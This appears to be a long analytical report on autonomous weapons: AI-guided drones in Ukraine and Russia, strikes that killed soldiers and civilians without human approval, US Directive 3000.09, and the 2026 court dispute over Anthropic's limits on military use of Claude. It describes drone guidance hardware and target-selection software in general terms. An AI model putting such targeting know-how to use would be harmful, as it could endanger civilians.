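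A Ukrainian government test in September 2026 is better evidence. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on from at least 500 metres and hit the vehicle without the pilot touching the controls. Six companies passed by hitting it twice.

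If every system had a true hit rate of 75 percent, about six of the seven would pass on average. If the rate were 50 percent, six or more would pass only about 6 percent of the time. The result therefore supports CSIS's figures, at least on a test range. The ministry doesn't mention any jamming, smoke or enemy fire.

The software is cheap compared with the drones it saves. The Fourth Law's module cost about $50 to $100 at the time of the CSIS study. If a drone costs $500 without the module and succeeds 15 percent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. With a $100 module and a 75 percent success rate, each hit costs $800. Even a pilot who hits half the time without the module spends $1,000 per hit.

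### From thousands of drones to tens of thousands

In 2024 Ukraine ordered 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million it contracted for that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reports Bondar's estimate that the armed forces wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones they bought in 2025, or about a million. There is no published count of how many of these they received.

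The number of drone attacks has grown, if Ukrainian figures are even roughly right. Ukrinform's *Over 66,000 enemy targets in September* reports the army's claim that drones hit 66,500 targets in September 2025. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) puts the number for June 2026 above 200,000. Both totals include drones without AI. The defence ministry says successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September 2026, but doesn't give the January number.

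The Hornet, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, is a loitering munition, a drone that can search an area before diving on a target. It has a range of more than 200 kilometres. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, reports that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in about three months and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. That would mean Ukraine used as many Hornets in one summer as all the AI drones it ordered in 2024. The figures come from a single unnamed defence source.

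Russia has also put computers on its drones. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described both armies as adding limited machine-learning functions as a step toward more capable systems. That autumn, BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reported that a captured Russian drone could find targets and neither sent nor received radio signals. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* names two such types, the V2U and the MS001. Both carry the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that starts at $249. The V2U navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain.

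### Interceptor drones

Russia also sends large numbers of Shaheds, Iranian-designed long-range attack drones, against Ukrainian cities. Most fly a programmed route and make few decisions of their own, according to *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), an Ars Technica article. Shooting them down with expensive missiles would be wasteful, so Ukraine has built small drones that chase them.

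Interceptors flown by people were first deployed in August 2025, according to *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Varenikova, 2026). *50% More Shahed Drones Shot Down in the Corps’ Area of Responsibility* (7th Air Assault Corps, 2025) credits them with nine of the 16 Shaheds downed in the corps' sector that September. AI-driven systems played a much smaller part in air defence. They had destroyed dozens of Russian drones by June 2026, while Russia could launch hundreds in one night.

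Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) describes a more automated interceptor that shot down a Shahed in the Kharkiv region. The operator selects a target on a screen with one click. The drone then flies towards it, recognises it with its own camera and steers into it. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the system automated 95 percent of the engagement, but it is unclear whether this means 95 percent of the steps or of the time. The remaining 5 percent includes the decision to attack, which a human still makes.

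Speed is the main reason to automate the rest. Russia's newer jet-powered drones fly at 500 to 600 kilometres per hour, and at 550 they cover 10 kilometres in 65 seconds. Ukraine intercepts 95 percent of Shaheds, according to Euromaidan Press, but only 55 percent of the jets, according to Zoria (2026), *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*. On those figures, a jet is nine times as likely to get through. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, citing Russian internal documents, said Moscow planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027. Russia has also begun fitting jammers to Shaheds, which gives Ukraine another reason to make interceptors less dependent on radio.

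These interceptors fight other aircraft, but the fight is much simpler than the one VENOM's agents are preparing for. A Shahed has a familiar shape, carries no crew and normally doesn't shoot back. If the software picks the wrong aircraft, it will most likely destroy a friendly drone.

### Two fighters over the Black Sea

On 2 May 2025, Ukrainian sea drones fired missiles at piloted Russian fighters near the port of Novorossiysk. Ukraine's military intelligence service first claimed to have hit one Su-30. Its director, Kyrylo Budanov, then told The War Zone that AIM-9 Sidewinders had hit two. RBC-Ukraine (2025) reports that Ukraine sent three Magura V7 boats and two of them fired.

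The evidence that one fighter was shot down is fairly good. The War Zone's *Two Russian Su-30 Flankers Downed By AIM-9s Fired From Drone Boats* (2025) notes that video of the first loss appeared online and that it had also been reported by Russian Telegram channels, which had no obvious reason to invent a Russian defeat. The claim of a second loss rests on the word of Budanov, who said there was no video, and The War Zone couldn't verify his account. Kasapoglu (2025), in *Ukraine Military Situation Report*, sensibly puts the number of fighters lost at "at least one".

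The boat defeated piloted fighters, which no uncrewed jet has yet done, but this isn't evidence of autonomy. Any Sidewinder missile steers itself towards heat after launch, and a person can steer the boat by radio, choose the target and fire. No account describes software choosing the aircraft or when to fire.

In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS calls it the first fully unmanned operation, but people controlled all the machines remotely.

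### Attacks that nobody approved

The best-known claim of an unsupervised attack on soldiers comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. New Scientist published it on 10 June 2026 (Oxford Internet Institute, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). Kokhanovskyi said that about two years earlier a Ukrainian unit had sent ten quadcopters to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. After flying three to five kilometres, they switched to a "Terminator" mode in which they attacked anything their software recognised as a target. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reports that the operators saw no video and couldn't intervene. Piloted drones later found a few dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

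HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* points out that Kokhanovskyi did not oversee the test himself. Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* adds that nobody has published video or other proof. Artillery or an ordinary drone could have killed soldiers at the same spot. Kokhanovskyi sells drones, so he had a reason to make the technology sound effective, although admitting to an attack that the ministry's rules forbid could hurt his business. The test may well have happened, but the evidence that these drones killed those soldiers is weak.

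The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is stronger. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front, hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded. It killed three civilians: Oleksii Svirin, Roman Karpii and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Kramer (2026) investigated the attack for The New York Times. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports his findings that the drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that two carried Jetson Orin computers. Ukrainian officials said the unencrypted computer data included images of the terrain and code specifying what the drone should attack, most likely propane tanks.

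A missing antenna shows that nobody was flying the drone at the end, but not that the software chose a target, since a drone can also fly blindly to a set of coordinates. The code is therefore the crucial evidence, and the description of it comes from one side in the war. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was a Jetson Orin, which supports the account of the hardware but not of the code.

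In the strike reported in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), people chose the petrol station and the software apparently chose which object there to hit, so headlines like this one make the case sound simpler than it was. The drone missed because it failed to get round a building. The deaths are better evidence of unreliable flying than of faulty recognition, because the software did not mistake the victims for its target. Bondar told the Times that this was the first documented case of civilians killed by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

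Ukraine has tested similar systems on fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back* reports that a former defence minister said the tests killed no civilians. He had an obvious interest in saying so.

The Hornet may be a much larger case. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, says in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a "rough target area" more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them". If nobody confirms those targets, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon system in daily use. But the ministry says a person still decides on every strike. Brown and the ministry could both be right if operators watch the video and approve each attack,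 or if the ministry counts the launch as the decision. Neither Brown nor Janes' unnamed source says which is the case.

Such attacks will always be hard to document. A drone without a radio link sends back no video, so investigators have to rely on wreckage and on the word of the people who launched it.

### Necessity or haste

Supporters of autonomy argue that Ukraine has little choice because Russia has far more soldiers and its jammers defeat remotely flown drones. Terminal guidance gets more hits from the same number of drones, and CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, discusses how a country at war should balance survival and ethics. The dilemma resembles the two-country game in which each side does better by deploying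 early, but in Ukraine waiting may lead to deaths within the same week.

This is a strong argument for terminal guidance but a weaker one for software that searches for targets. If CSIS's figures are right, drones already hit 70 to 80 percent of the time when a person chooses the target, so letting software choose would add little to the hit rate. It would let one operator launch many drones and let those drones hunt moving targets beyond the reach of a reliable link. Both abilities would help an army short of people, but neither is needed to overcome jamming near the target.

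The opposite view is that both armies are adopting this software faster than they can find its faults. Fedorov said Kharkiv's interceptor went from prototype to combat in less than a year, and that results at the front determined which versions were kept. The ministry called its September 2026 trial the first large-scale test of automatic guidance with a single scenario and clear criteria. By then, Ukrainian units were using more than 70 AI systems to strike targets. Soldiers can quickly learn in combat whether a drone hits its target, but not reliably how often it chooses the wrong one, especially if nobody sees the attack.

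The same error rate can also do far more harm in one place than in another. Suppose software recognises 95 percent of military trucks and mistakes 5 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones. Near the front, where perhaps 95 of every 100 vehicles are military, fewer than one attack in 300 would hit a civilian vehicle. On a road far behind the lines, where only five in 100 are military, half of the attacks would hit civilian vehicles.

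Some developers and soldiers choose not to use full autonomy. The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes machine guns that detect and track people automatically, but told the BBC that it keeps automatic firing off because Russians and Ukrainians may wear the same uniform. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose regiment flies drones with terminal guidance, told New Scientist that his soldiers never let a drone choose its own target. The ministry's rules still require a person to confirm each target, although Kokhanovskyi says officials and companies are discussing whether to relax the rules.

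Before relaxing them, the ministry could measure wrong choices as well as hits. The armoured vehicle was the only target the ministry mentioned in its September test. In a harder test, it could put a civilian van on the same road and count how often the software attacked the van.

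## American rules on autonomous weapons and the dispute with Anthropic

Ukraine's defence ministry still requires a person to confirm each target. The United States has no such general rule. Its policy, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, lets the armed forces develop and use autonomous weapons under certain conditions. In 2026 a related dispute reached court over whether Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, could sell the model to the Pentagon while forbidding its use in such weapons.

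### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The Arms Control Association noted the omission, and Human Rights Watch (2023) wrote that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clarify ambiguities in the 2012 version. The wording was probably deliberate. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the phrase has long been central to the American position at the United Nations.

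A commander can exercise judgment over the use of force without approving each shot. She does so when she decides to send a jet into an area, if she knows how its software picks targets and what else is flying there. Other parts of the directive support this reading. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, break off or ask an operator. Operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off. The armed forces must test it under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. These rules are meant to ensure that the people in charge can predict what the weapon will do. A jet that hunts for ten minutes over empty ocean might therefore meet the standard with nobody watching, though it might not if it were near an airliner route.

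A flexible standard can suit many kinds of weapon, but outsiders will find it hard to show that any particular weapon fails to meet it. The directive also accepts some mistakes. It requires the Pentagon to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" but gives no number.

Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes that the directive binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA or the police. The directive also exempts cyber weapons, mines, unarmed aircraft and any software that is not part of a weapon system. A program that lists targets for officers to consider would probably fall outside it.

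### Which weapons need senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

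Before development, the reviewers check that the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and comes with a realistic test plan. Before fielding, they check the test results and the operators' training. Engineers must also have shown they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended. Lawyers examine the weapon at both stages.

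Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, are exempt from this review if they have no autonomous mode. Weapons that an operator supervises and can stop are exempt if they attack equipment to defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle against a sudden or massed attack. Supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles are exempt too, as are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

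An approved weapon needs a new review if a change makes its algorithms, missions or targets "substantially differ" from the approved ones. This could matter for the uncrewed jets, because Shield AI hopes to update their software overnight between sorties. A new class of target would probably count as a substantial change and a correction to the way a jet turns probably would not, but many updates would fall between the two.

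The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and if the reviewers approve one, it goes ahead. Human Rights Watch objects that the directive therefore helps the United States develop and buy such weapons.

### An uncrewed jet ordered to defend an area

Suppose the Air Force orders a Fury to defend airspace 100 kilometres wide for an hour, with an F-22 nearby. How the directive treats the Fury depends on what the order allows it to do.

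| What the jet may do | Type of weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Fire only at contacts the F-22 pilot has selected | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Shoot down missiles aimed at the F-22, while the pilot can stop it | Supervised autonomous | Probably not |
| Fire back at an aircraft that attacks the jet itself, while an operator can stop it | Supervised autonomous | Probably not |
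| Attack any aircraft of an enemy type in the area, while an operator can stop it | Supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Do the same with nobody able to stop it | Autonomous | Yes |

Attacking every aircraft of an enemy type in the area needs review even with human supervision, because the exemption for supervised weapons covers defending bases and vehicles, not airspace. Firing back in self-defence probably does not need review, despite the danger of escalation, provided that a piloted enemy fighter counts as equipment. It probably does, since armed forces use the term "materiel" for aircraft as well as spare parts, but the attack would still kill the pilot.

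Supervision also depends on a radio link. If the enemy jams the link, nobody can stop the jet, and the exemption no longer has a basis unless the designers make the jet hold its fire whenever it loses contact.

The Air Force goes further than the directive by requiring that a human operator always decide when its uncrewed jets fire. It could drop that requirement without breaking the directive, provided the jets then passed the senior review.

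### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon depends on private companies for much of its AI, and some of them have tried to set limits on its use. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to find vehicles and people in drone video. Google worked on the project, but thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest. In June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Project Maven continued with other contractors, including the data company Palantir.

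Google removed the pledge from its principles in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. That summer the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes an intimate relationship between the military and all four companies, based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain.

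### The demand and the refusal

Anthropic, unlike Google in 2018, wanted to keep its military business. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened and sets out facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. The company let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could not see or block the Pentagon's requests to Claude.

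In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, extended the demand to every supplier. His *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department) ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. In the section on responsible AI, Hegseth promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

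The word "lawful" limits autonomous weapons less than it may seem to. Directive 3000.09 is a Pentagon policy, not an act of Congress, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. A contract for all lawful uses would let the Pentagon put Claude into any autonomous weapon that its officials approved. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the three officials who approve such weapons before development.

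Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on autonomous weapons by saying that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

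Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to buy and too important to do without.

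Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. DW reports that on the same day Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the dispute was mainly about who sets the limits. But "human involvement" could mean only a commander's order before take-off, and the directive permits weapons that need no further involvement.

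### The blacklisting

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade every company that does business with the military to do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

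Michael wrote the government's justification afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also objected that the company had grown hostile in the press and had demanded a role in approving operational decisions. Michael later said the last charge referred to a meeting in December 2025, where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

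If his account is right, this is one of the government's better points, because an officer under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. But the officer would have to call only about a use that the contract prohibited, and without the offer of an exception, there would have been no way to get that use approved.

On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

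### Two laws and two rulings

The government had made its designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended one designation on 26 March, according to Anthropic (2026) in its brief for the other case. On 27 August she ruled that the designation was unlawful. The law behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. By the time of that ruling, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down.

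Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic, and that this violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She also found that they should have given the company a chance to respond before acting.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that FASCSA covers risks from "any person". The majority held that the supplier need not have hostile intent, and that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company did nothing further to the model.

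*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the American law firm Steptoe, describes the evidence as Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would break its terms of use. The record in California makes both points look weaker. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. The second point may refer to an unnamed Anthropic executive's conversation with a military software vendor, in which the executive questioned a use of Claude. Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company had no objection to that use.

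The court also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before they use it, which limits the risk from updates.

The majority's general concern is stronger than these examples. Nobody can test a language model on every request it will receive, so a model that has learned to refuse some requests may also refuse a lawful order at a bad moment. Two judges stressed this unpredictability at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But if Claude is too unpredictable to rely on in an operation, it is also too unpredictable to choose whom to kill, and Anthropic set its limit for that reason. The Pentagon would face the same problem with a competitor's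 model.

The two courts also disagreed about the motive. The Washington majority held that officials had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public views on AI safety. The refusal did start the quarrel, since Hegseth's ultimatum was about that term. But it does not explain why he tried to cut the company off from business unrelated to the military, or why his announcement accused it of "arrogance and betrayal". Lin's explanation accounts for both better.

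On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026), and the court had not announced a decision by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

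### The position in December 2026

Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban, but the ruling in Washington lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its own contracts. A contractor has to remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells it to in writing, according to Mondaq. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the military was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic.

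On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him from the interview as saying that the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the court record. He may have been describing other terms, such as those for commercial customers, or exaggerating.

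Other parts of the government still use Anthropic's models. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported on 1 December that vetted public-sector security teams could now use Claude Mythos 5.2, which finds software flaws, through a cloud service for the American government. Some participants in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in four months, though Anthropic did not publish how serious they were or how many had been fixed. This cooperation counts against the idea that the company might sabotage government systems, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that Claude's limits make it unsuitable for combat.

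### The government's case and the company's

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that the president and Congress should decide what the armed forces may do, because they answer to voters and Anthropic does not. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, an officer would need to know whose software was in each system before giving an order, and a company could demand new terms when a contract came up for renewal during a war. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It says operational decisions belong to the military, and that its limits concern broad areas of use rather than particular operations.

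The democratic argument shows that a company shouldn't direct military operations, but not that it must sell its product for every lawful purpose. As Lin noted, nobody disputes that the Pentagon may choose another vendor. The argument would also be stronger if Congress had decided when a machine may choose whom to kill, but so far the Pentagon's main rule on this is its own directive.

Anthropic's best argument is that a maker knows where its product fails. An aircraft manufacturer can set a maximum speed without usurping the commander's role. Small errors also add up when a language model works through a long task unsupervised. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only 82 percent of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. Mistakes matter more in war because an attack on the wrong target cannot be undone, while an error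 in an office document can often be corrected later.

The Pentagon can reply that it also tests models and knows more than Anthropic about combat. The directive would require realistic tests of any autonomous weapon that used Claude. Still, a supplier's warning about its own product deserves weight, because the supplier has a commercial reason to keep quiet. The two sides could have agreed on a reliability test to decide when the limit on weapons should end.

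Such a test would not settle the dispute over surveillance, because software that tracks millions of people more accurately is also more useful to a government that wants to abuse it. The limit on surveillance rests mainly on a view about democracy. An elected government has a stronger claim to decide questions about democracy than questions about software, but citizens also have good reason to want a check on a government that watches them.

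The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former heads of the armed services, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity.

### Language models and the agents that fly fighters

Claude is a large language model, a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text and writes its answers a small piece at a time. It can also act by sending commands to other software. The agents that flew the X-62A are much smaller and do one job, which is to turn fewer than 100 numbers about the fight into a few control settings. They can't read an order or discuss a target.

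Suppose a control network takes in 100 numbers, passes them through two layers of 256 units and produces four commands. It has about 92,000 connections (100 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 × 4). A language model with 100 billion connections would be roughly a million times as large. It would also be slow. If it took two seconds to answer, two jets closing at 600 metres per second would be 1.2 kilometres nearer to each other by then.

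The dispute therefore has little bearing on whether software can fly a fighter. Anthropic's terms don't govern the agents that Shield AI and Lockheed Martin train for air combat, and Amodei's doubts about Claude are not evidence about a network trained on millions of practice interceptions.

The dispute matters more for how targets and tasks are chosen than for how the jets fly. A language model could read intelligence reports, propose targets or turn a pilot's spoken order into tasks for several jets. The jets would remain semi-autonomous if a person selected the targets, but if the model sent its own choices straight to them, the whole arrangement would be an autonomous weapon system, even though small networks still did the flying. Anthropic's terms would forbid using Claude this way. The blacklisting could also affect the jets indirectly, because some defence contractors use Claude to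 make their products and might have to change tools.

### What a company's refusal can achieve

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", and he apologised for the memo afterwards. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and any use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems".

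On their face, these limits are at least as strict as the two Anthropic defended, and they seem to conflict with Hegseth's order that every contract allow any lawful use. The full terms may explain this, for example if they forbid only what law or Pentagon policy already forbids. But if the limits are as strict as they appear, the Pentagon accepted from one company the kind of limits for which it blacklisted another, which would undermine its claim that such limits endanger operations.

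The two refusals had similar practical effects. Google left Project Maven, and other contractors continued the work. Anthropic kept Claude out of autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon moved to competitors' models. A refusal can delay a programme while the buyer switches supplier, and it can make a disagreement public, as happened here through the court papers. But it can't keep a capability from a state that can buy it elsewhere, and each seller has a commercial reason to accept terms that a rival has refused.

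Refusing is also expensive. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It could bear the loss because it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, but a smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have had to give in. A company can also change its mind, as Google did after seven years.

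A law would avoid these weaknesses because it would bind every supplier and the Pentagon. It would also answer Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives", since elected representatives would write it. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI.

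## The case for restraint and the replies to it

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that the weapons can't comply with the law of war, that nobody could fairly be blamed when they kill unlawfully, that being killed by a machine is an indignity, and that the software is too unpredictable. Most of these critics had in mind robots that hunt people on the ground. Some of their arguments are much weaker for uncrewed jets, which mostly hunt other aircraft.

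### Who judges whether an attack is lawful

International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects. It also bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, a rule called proportionality. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this law, argues that both rules require a person to judge the particular situation. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front, which is a lawful target only during that use. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches a stored profile, such as a shape or a radar echo, and the vehicle looks the same whether or not the army is using it.

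Proportionality is even harder to put into a profile. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, pointed out that the number of civilian deaths an attack may risk depends on how much the target matters, whether there will be another chance to attack it, and what other means are available. He doubted that a computer could weigh these things without human-level general intelligence. Large language models, which came later, can at least discuss such questions, but the small networks that fly fighters cannot.

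The usual reply, which fits the American directive, is that the commander makes the judgement when she sends the weapon. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American specialists in the law of war, argued in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that a commander could lawfully use an autonomous weapon against, for example, tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping routes. On this view, existing law is enough, because it already forbids using the weapon where it can't tell targets from civilians. Anews reports that governments remain divided over whether existing law is enough.

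The ICRC accepts that a person always makes the decision to launch, but it objects to how much that person has to foresee. A commander using a guided missile judges one attack on one target, whereas before switching on an autonomous weapon she has to judge every attack it might make anywhere in its area for as long as it is active. Her judgement becomes less reliable the longer the weapon is active. If the chance that an unexpected civilian aircraft enters the area is 2 percent an hour, it rises to about 22 percent over a 12-hour patrol.

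The disagreement is therefore more about whether the law is clear enough than about what it requires. The ICRC says that a rigorous legal review under today's rules should produce many of the limits it wants, but it asks for a treaty because governments read those rules differently. The legal argument supports limits on autonomous weapons, but it doesn't show that every such weapon is unlawful.

The duty to take precautions is a bigger problem for fast weapons. Attackers must do what they can to call off an attack if they learn that the target is civilian. The ICRC argues that using a weapon too fast to stop is no excuse for failing to do so, and that the rules may require a slower weapon if it would do the job. But the rules require only what is feasible, which depends partly on military considerations. A commander could fairly say that a slower weapon was not feasible against a missile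 30 seconds away, but could hardly say so about a transport aircraft an hour from its destination.

### Who is to blame

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of a sophisticated AI that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The AI chose to do this and did not malfunction, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A person who did the same would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whether the programmers, the commander or the machine should face trial in this case.

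The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, they can neither predict nor control what it does later, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander accepted the risk that the weapon would hit the wrong target, as she does with artillery shells. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, a court would be punishing her for a decision she did not control. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that matters morally, which Sparrow believes no machine ever will. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to bear the blame. He holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using these weapons is wrong.

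One reply is that the machine doesn't choose anything in the sense this argument depends on. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later paper in the same journal, argues that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. If the weapon is a tool, its makers and users are responsible for it as they would be for any dangerous tool. A commander who sends an untested jet into crowded airspace is reckless, and a company that hides a fault is negligent, regardless of what the software then does. If everyone took proper care and the weapon still killed the wrong people, their deaths were an accident of the kind that can happen with any weapon.

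This answer works well for the agents in today's aircraft. Lockheed's 2020 agent turned measurements into control settings, and its designers chose the rewards that shaped it. Sparrow said that the weapons of 2007 resembled artillery in this respect, and that his argument applies more strongly as weapons become more autonomous. A language model that planned its own attacks would come closer to the case he imagined.

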